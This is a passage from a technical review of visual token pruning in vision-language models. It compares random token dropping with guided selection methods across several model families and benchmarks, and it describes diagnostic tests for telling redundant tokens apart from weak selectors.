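where qᵢ is the i-th scaled value. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the number is low. Cutting LLaVA-1.5-7B to 64 tokens gave these scores, with attention taken from the image encoder's class token:

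| Test | Effective rank | Attention | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, text translation | 49 | 100 | 80 |
| MME, numerical calculation | 58 | 55 | 40 |
| ScienceQA | 74 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| MME, OCR | 78 | 140 | 130 |
| MME, counting | 102 | 120 | 140 |
| MME, scenes | 103 | 157 | 168 |
| POPE | 106 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
| MME, position | 109 | 105 | 111 |

Attention-based selection works better on plain images, where the encoder's attention concentrates on a few regions, and diversity-based selection works better on cluttered ones. Several of the MME subtasks have only a few dozen questions, so each result is weak evidence on its own, but a separate test supports the pattern. When Baek and colleagues had VisPruner keep more tokens chosen by attention on plain images and more tokens chosen for diversity on cluttered ones, its relative performance at 64 tokens rose from 92.8% to 93.8%. Doing the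 reverse lowered it to 91.8%.

Wen and colleagues' random-dropping results at 64 tokens, which start from the same unpruned scores, suggest that random dropping does not do well on cluttered images, even though it also spreads its tokens out. It scores 70.4 on POPE, 7 points behind attention-based selection and almost 16 behind diversity-based selection. On ScienceQA it is within 3 points of both.

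The ranking can also depend on what counts as an error. When the model writes captions from 64 tokens, it mentions 76.4% of the objects present with DivPrune, compared with 69.3% with selection by encoder attention. But 57.4% of the captions written with DivPrune name an object that is not in the image, compared with 45.4% of those written with encoder attention.

### LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3

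An 88.9% cut always leaves 64 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Under Peng and colleagues' settings, Qwen2.5-VL receives between 256 and 1,280 image tokens, so the same cut leaves between 28 and 142.

To compare models, the benchmarks must be the same and must depend on the image. ScienceQA and SEED-Bench-2-Plus hardly do, which leaves MME, English MMBench and POPE from the five that Peng and colleagues ran on all three families. Averaged over these, the models retain the following shares of their unpruned scores at 88.9% pruning:

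| Model | Random, layer 0 | DivPrune, layer 0 | Random, layer 2 | FastV, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.2% (layer not stated) | 99.2% | – | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.9% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.0% | 93.5% | 88.1% | 93.0% |

Random dropping hurts Qwen2.5-VL more than LLaVA-1.5, but it hurts InternVL3 no more than LLaVA-1.5, so newer models are not always more fragile. *D²Pruner* reports a similar difference between Qwen and InternVL models with guided methods. At 90% pruning, FastV keeps about 75% of Qwen2.5-VL's score on both MME and POPE, compared with 85% of InternVL-2.5's score on MME and 94% on POPE. Qwen2.5-VL's merged tokens may explain some of its larger loss, but InternVL models also merge patches, so merging cannot be the full explanation.

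The smaller models show that these patterns belong to the families and are not accidents of one checkpoint. The table gives the gap in average score to random dropping at the same layer:

| Model | Method | 66.7% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DivPrune | +2.6 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | FastV, without MME | +0.2 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| InternVL3-1B | DivPrune | +2.9 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
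| InternVL3-1B | FastV | −1.7 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

The second row leaves out MME because FastV and GPrune share an implausible score of 20.6 on it at the highest ratio. FastV ties with random dropping and then falls behind on both Qwen models, but on both InternVL models it starts behind and ends ahead. Random dropping at 66.7% leaves InternVL3-1B, the smallest model, with 65.5 on MMBench at layer 0 but only 35.2 after layer 2, which may be a fault in the test setup. Without MMBench and MIA-Bench, where scores also drop sharply after layer 2, the gaps for FastV are −1.6, +0.7 and +2.0, so FastV still starts behind and ends ahead.

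There are few random baselines for models newer than these. *TwinPrune* reports several for InternVL-3.5-8B without fine-tuning, but they are hard to trust. With half the tokens removed after layer 15, random dropping scores above the unpruned model on MMBench, POPE and ScienceQA, although another table in the paper shows that random dropping at that layer changes no answers on MMBench or POPE. In the harsher settings, DivPrune and DART score zero on all three benchmarks, which Liu and colleagues flag as invalid output. On TextVQA, FastV scores 13 points below random dropping after layer 3 but 25 points above it at layer 0, where FastV has no attention scores to use unless it takes them from somewhere else. The fine-tuned comparison does not have these problems. Cho and colleagues' uniform rows for Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 are the other main evidence on newer models.

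Models that generate text differently may need their own tests. Diffusion-based models, for example, fill in many words of an answer at once over repeated passes, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* that pruning hurts them much more than it hurts LLaVA-NeXT.

### Results that rest on LLaVA-1.5 alone

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and several of the comparisons with random dropping exist only for it:

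- Pooling beats random dropping at 75% pruning and loses to it at 88.9%.
- Forcing FastV to spread its tokens over the image recovers most of its deficit.
- Random dropping beats FastV on RefCOCO. Endo and colleagues' grid supports this on a second model, but that model also uses a 2023 language model.
- Selection that uses the question beats random dropping on Visual Haystacks.
- FastV reads text better than random dropping at moderate ratios. On Qwen2.5-VL it already reads worse at 66.7%.
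- DivPrune's lead over random dropping grows several-fold between 66.7% and 88.9%. On the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models it is there from the start and changes much less.

Baek and colleagues' split between plain and cluttered images also comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, though their adaptive method performs well on other models. DivPrune's advantage over random dropping has much broader support because it appears at all three pruning ratios on both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

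## Testing whether a tie with random means redundant tokens or weak selection

A tie between a guided method and random dropping has two possible explanations. The image tokens may be interchangeable, so that almost any subset of a given size works equally well. Or some subsets may be much better than others, but the method fails to find them.

When guided selection only matches random dropping, one way to find the cause is to search for a much better token subset of the same size. If the search finds one, the tokens were not interchangeable and the selection was weak. Failing to find one doesn't prove the tokens are redundant, because the search may have missed it.

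### A search for better subsets

Cho and colleagues ran such a search on Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. They drop tokens before the language model and keep the remaining tokens' original positions. Their main set has 2,226 questions on 900 images, 100 from each of nine benchmarks. For most controls, they use Qwen3-VL on a smaller set of 392 questions on 180 images.

A subset chosen for one question could lack what another question needs, so they look for a single subset per image that supports many questions. The model GPT-5.6-SOL writes about 34 short questions and answers for each image, without access to the benchmark's own questions about it. A subset S scores well on generated question j if the pruned model gives a high probability to each of the L tokens in the reference answer:

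fⱼ(S) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L)

The exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The objective is the average over all M generated questions:

F(S) = (1/M) Σⱼ fⱼ(S)

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search adds one token at a time:

1. Start with no image tokens.
2. Draw a fifth of the generated questions at random.
3. Try adding each remaining image token in turn, and compute the average score on the drawn questions.
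4. Keep the token that gives the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, with a new draw each time, until the subset holds 30% of the tokens.

For any smaller budget, the subset is the first tokens in this sequence. For an image with 945 tokens, the search compares about 228,000 candidate subsets and takes 28 minutes on one H100 graphics card. It is therefore too slow for practical pruning, but it can be used as a diagnostic.

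### How much better the searched subsets are

The table shows relative performance on the small set, with uniform selection used in place of random dropping. "Best existing method" is the highest-scoring of 14 baselines at each keep ratio.

| Selection | 5% kept | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 74.7% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| Best existing method | 63.0% | 73.1% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
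| Searched | 79.2% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Searched, benchmark information withheld | 74.2% | 86.1% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Searched, overlapping questions removed | 70.5% | 77.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

With 20% of the tokens, VisPruner retains 74.9% of the unpruned performance, tying with uniform selection. A subset of the same size found by search retains 96.2%, so the choice of tokens matters and the tie came from weak selection.

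The main set shows similar gains. The searched subsets beat uniform selection by 16.3 raw benchmark points on Qwen3-VL and 18.5 on Gemma 4, averaged over the six keep ratios. The 95% intervals extend less than 2 points either way.

Some of this advantage comes from generated questions that happen to match the benchmark's. Cho and colleagues used a language model to find generated questions about the same visual facts as the benchmark questions, removed them and searched again. At a keep ratio of 20%, the result fell from 96.2% to 91.4%, while removing the same share of questions at random lowered it only to 95.4%. Without the matching questions, the lead over uniform selection is still almost 17 points.

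The search's lead over the best existing method is less certain. At a keep ratio of 30%, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points once the overlapping questions are removed, while repeated searches with different random seeds differ by almost 4 points. The results at that ratio still show that tokens are not interchangeable, but they don't show that the best existing method could be improved much.

In the other control, the prompt for generating questions left out the benchmark's name, description and example questions. The searched subset then retained 92.8% at a keep ratio of 20%. Cho and colleagues did not combine the two controls or repeat them on Gemma 4. Questions from another model, Opus 5, gave 93.6%, so the result does not depend on one question writer. With a quarter of the original questions, about nine per image, the searched subset retained 86.3%, well above uniform selection.

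The searched subsets also produced better image descriptions, although the search used only short answers. A judge model rated the descriptions from 0 to 5. Averaged over the six ratios, the searched subsets scored 1.1 points higher than uniform selection on Qwen3-VL and 1.2 points higher on Gemma 4. This makes it unlikely that the search only found tokens that push the model towards particular answers.

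### Where the search finds little or fails

The gains are largest on documents, infographics and charts. On TextVQA with Qwen3-VL, the searched subsets improve quickly at small budgets and then level off, and several existing methods overtake them at larger budgets. TextVQA images had the fewest generated questions, 26 on average and sometimes only 2, which may have limited the search. With Gemma 4, however, the searched subsets stay ahead of existing methods on TextVQA.

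On MME with Gemma 4, several methods that prune inside the language model beat the subsets found by search at every keep ratio. These methods use the question and let the early layers process the whole image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token choice. On Qwen3-VL, most methods reach similar MME scores at moderate budgets, and the search provides little evidence that tokens aren't interchangeable on that benchmark.

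A search that fails to beat uniform selection does not prove that the tokens are interchangeable. When Cho and colleagues scored every candidate on all the generated questions instead of a random fifth, the chosen subset retained 75.6% at a keep ratio of 20%, about the same as uniform selection. The same variant reached 83.0% with a different set of generated questions. If they had seen only the 75.6% result, the tokens would have looked far more interchangeable than they are.

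They suggest that using every question at each step overfits the search to the generated questions. Consistent with this, at a 30% keep ratio both versions averaged nearly the same score on the generated questions (0.68 and 0.69), but the full version scored more than 12 points lower on the benchmarks.

### Testing question by question

Repeated random dropping takes less compute, and its result can differ from question to question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, take the questions that the unpruned model answers correctly and randomly prune each image's tokens ten times. They call a question easy if the model still answers it correctly in at least eight of the ten draws, and hard if it does so in three or fewer.

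On LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens, more than 80% of the questions in MME, POPE and the English MMBench are easy. The tokens are close to interchangeable for these questions, so even a perfect selector has little to gain. On TextVQA, 48.5% of the questions are hard. A tie with random dropping on TextVQA would therefore suggest that the selector chooses poorly, while a tie on POPE may be weak evidence about the selector.

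The gap between the best and worst guided methods grows from 6.9 points on easy questions to 27.6 on hard ones. The guided methods' lead over random dropping on hard questions is less informative, because random dropping's failures define that group. For the same reason, random dropping's average with the three difficulty groups weighted equally falls only from 56.1% with 128 tokens to 55.0% with 32.

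Weighting each group by its actual share of questions avoids this problem. With 64 tokens, random dropping then preserves 79.9% of the correct answers, DivPrune 88.0% and FastV 83.1%. FastV's position is uncertain because the same table gives it a relative performance of 76.5%, compared with 85.5% for random dropping. By Li and colleagues' formula, relative accuracy cannot be lower than the share of correct answers preserved when both use the same right-or-wrong scores. FastV's 76.5% is lower than its 83.1%, so the two columns must differ in scoring or come from different runs.

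Counting preserved answers also removes a source of misleading ties. Pruning turns some wrong answers into right ones, and on LLaVA-1.5 these gains offset half to two thirds of the losses. Many of the gains don't come from better use of the image. Li and colleagues examined questions that the model newly answered correctly in all five of a separate set of random draws. The model could also answer about 45% of these questions without the image when the draws kept 196 tokens, and 76% when they kept 16. Random dropping can therefore match a guided method on accuracy while losing more of the model's original visual ability.

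Two guided methods with similar scores can also succeed on different questions. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* compares an attention-based and a diversity-based selection of 64 tokens on GQA. They score 56.0% and 58.7%, but on 13.4% of the questions only one of them leads to the correct answer. Two runs of the attention-based version with slightly altered images disagree on only 2.4%. The disagreement between two independent random draws would be a more useful measure of redundancy, but the paper does not report it.

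### Selecting tokens with the correct answer

Wu and colleagues found an even larger effect of token choice inside the language model. They ranked tokens by an information score that uses the correct answer's first token, then removed the lowest 75% at layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The pruned model outperformed the unpruned one by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA.

They do not say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere they report an MME accuracy of 68.6% for LLaVA-1.5, so the pruned model would reach about 88% if the gain is relative and 96% if it is in points.

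Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced distraction. In one example, the model attends to grass instead of the giraffes the question is about, and removing the grass tokens corrects the answer. Distraction may well contribute, but the score also uses information that no practical selector has. On MME, the first token is the whole answer, "yes" or "no", so the ranking favours any image token that pushes the model towards the correct word, whether or not it contains relevant evidence.

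Using the correct answer to select tokens could let the model answer almost every question correctly from tokens that hold no evidence. Suppose none of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens holds any evidence, and each shifts the log-odds of "yes" by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If the shifts add up, a random quarter of the tokens moves the total by about √144 · σ = 12σ, in either direction. The quarter that most favours the correct answer moves it by about 183σ towards that answer. Real shifts are not independent and do not simply add up, but using the correct answer still biases the result in the same direction.

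Even a choice between two token subsets can exceed the unpruned score if it uses the correct answer. On GQA, picking whichever of the attention-based and diversity-based selections answers each question correctly gives a combined score of about 64%, compared with 61.9% for the unpruned model. A real selector would have to choose without knowing the answer.

The gain therefore shows that the choice of tokens still strongly affects the output at layer 10, but it overstates what a usable selector could achieve. A fairer test would rank tokens using one question and evaluate them on another question about the same image. Cho and colleagues' search is closer to this test, especially after they remove overlapping questions.

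A selector that uses the correct answer can still choose a poor subset. Fu and colleagues gave the full model the correct answer and kept the image tokens that this answer attended to most. On LLaVA-NeXT-8B, this improved DocVQA scores by an average of 2.4 points over their trained scorer. Gains elsewhere were generally smaller and sometimes negative. A tie between this kind of selector and random dropping therefore doesn't prove that the tokens are redundant.

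The strongest evidence comes from training a selector on the correct answers and then running it without them. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for a video action classifier in *Principles of Visual Tokens for Efficient Video Understanding*. Random dropping matched or beat most existing methods. But when they ranked tokens by how strongly they supported the true label, a subset scored up to 9% higher than the full set. A small network trained to predict these rankings from the tokens alone also beat random dropping, so the earlier ties had come from weak selection.

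Hao and colleagues also explain that random dropping did so well because a few tokens held most of the value, and a random draw worked as long as it caught some of them. Accuracy fell sharply when fewer than 30% of the tokens remained. They caution that results for video classifiers may not carry over to vision-language models. However, a similar approach worked on Qwen3.5-4B, where the trained scorer in *Glance, then Select* clearly improved on DivPrune.

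### What a tie says about the image tokens

At layer 0, a tie is weak evidence that the tokens are redundant, because many selectors fail even when much better subsets exist. In Cho and colleagues' results at a keep ratio of 20%, 7 of the 13 existing selectors score below uniform selection or less than a point above it. If the tokens were interchangeable, every selector would. One selector's failure therefore raises the odds that the tokens are interchangeable by a factor of only 13/7, or about 1.9.

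Past the information horizon, a tie with random is strong evidence that the image tokens are redundant. Removing all of them there leaves the score unchanged, so no selector can preserve information the task still needs. This holds only for the task tested, since the horizon depends on the task.

In the layers just before the horizon, guided methods may already do no better than random dropping, even though removing every image token still lowers the score, as on TextVQA with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tokens at that depth seem largely interchangeable but still useful.

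Even if random dropping ties with guided selection past the horizon, the image tokens may have contained a lot of information when they entered the model, since the text tokens may have absorbed it by that point.

### Checks that separate the explanations

These checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Remove every image token at the same layer.** If the score stays the same, the task no longer needs them. At layer 0, this also reveals questions that the model can answer from the text alone. If the score falls, both explanations remain possible.
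- **Keep the tokens that the selector ranks lowest.** If they do much worse than a random set, as with Reverse FastV on LLaVA-1.5, the tokens probably differ in value, though position bias may explain part of the gap.
- **Repeat the random draw for each question.** If the answer stays correct in nearly every draw, the tokens are close to interchangeable for that question. If it changes often, a better selector has room to help.
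- **Compare answers, not just averages.** Count how many originally correct answers each method preserves, and how often two tied methods succeed on different questions. Use the disagreement between two random draws as the yardstick.
- **Train a selector and test it on new images without the answers.** If it clearly beats random dropping at the same layer and budget, the earlier tie came from weak selection.
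- **Search for a better subset using different questions from those in the test.** A large gain rules out interchangeable tokens. If the search fails, try another search method before concluding that the tokens are redundant.
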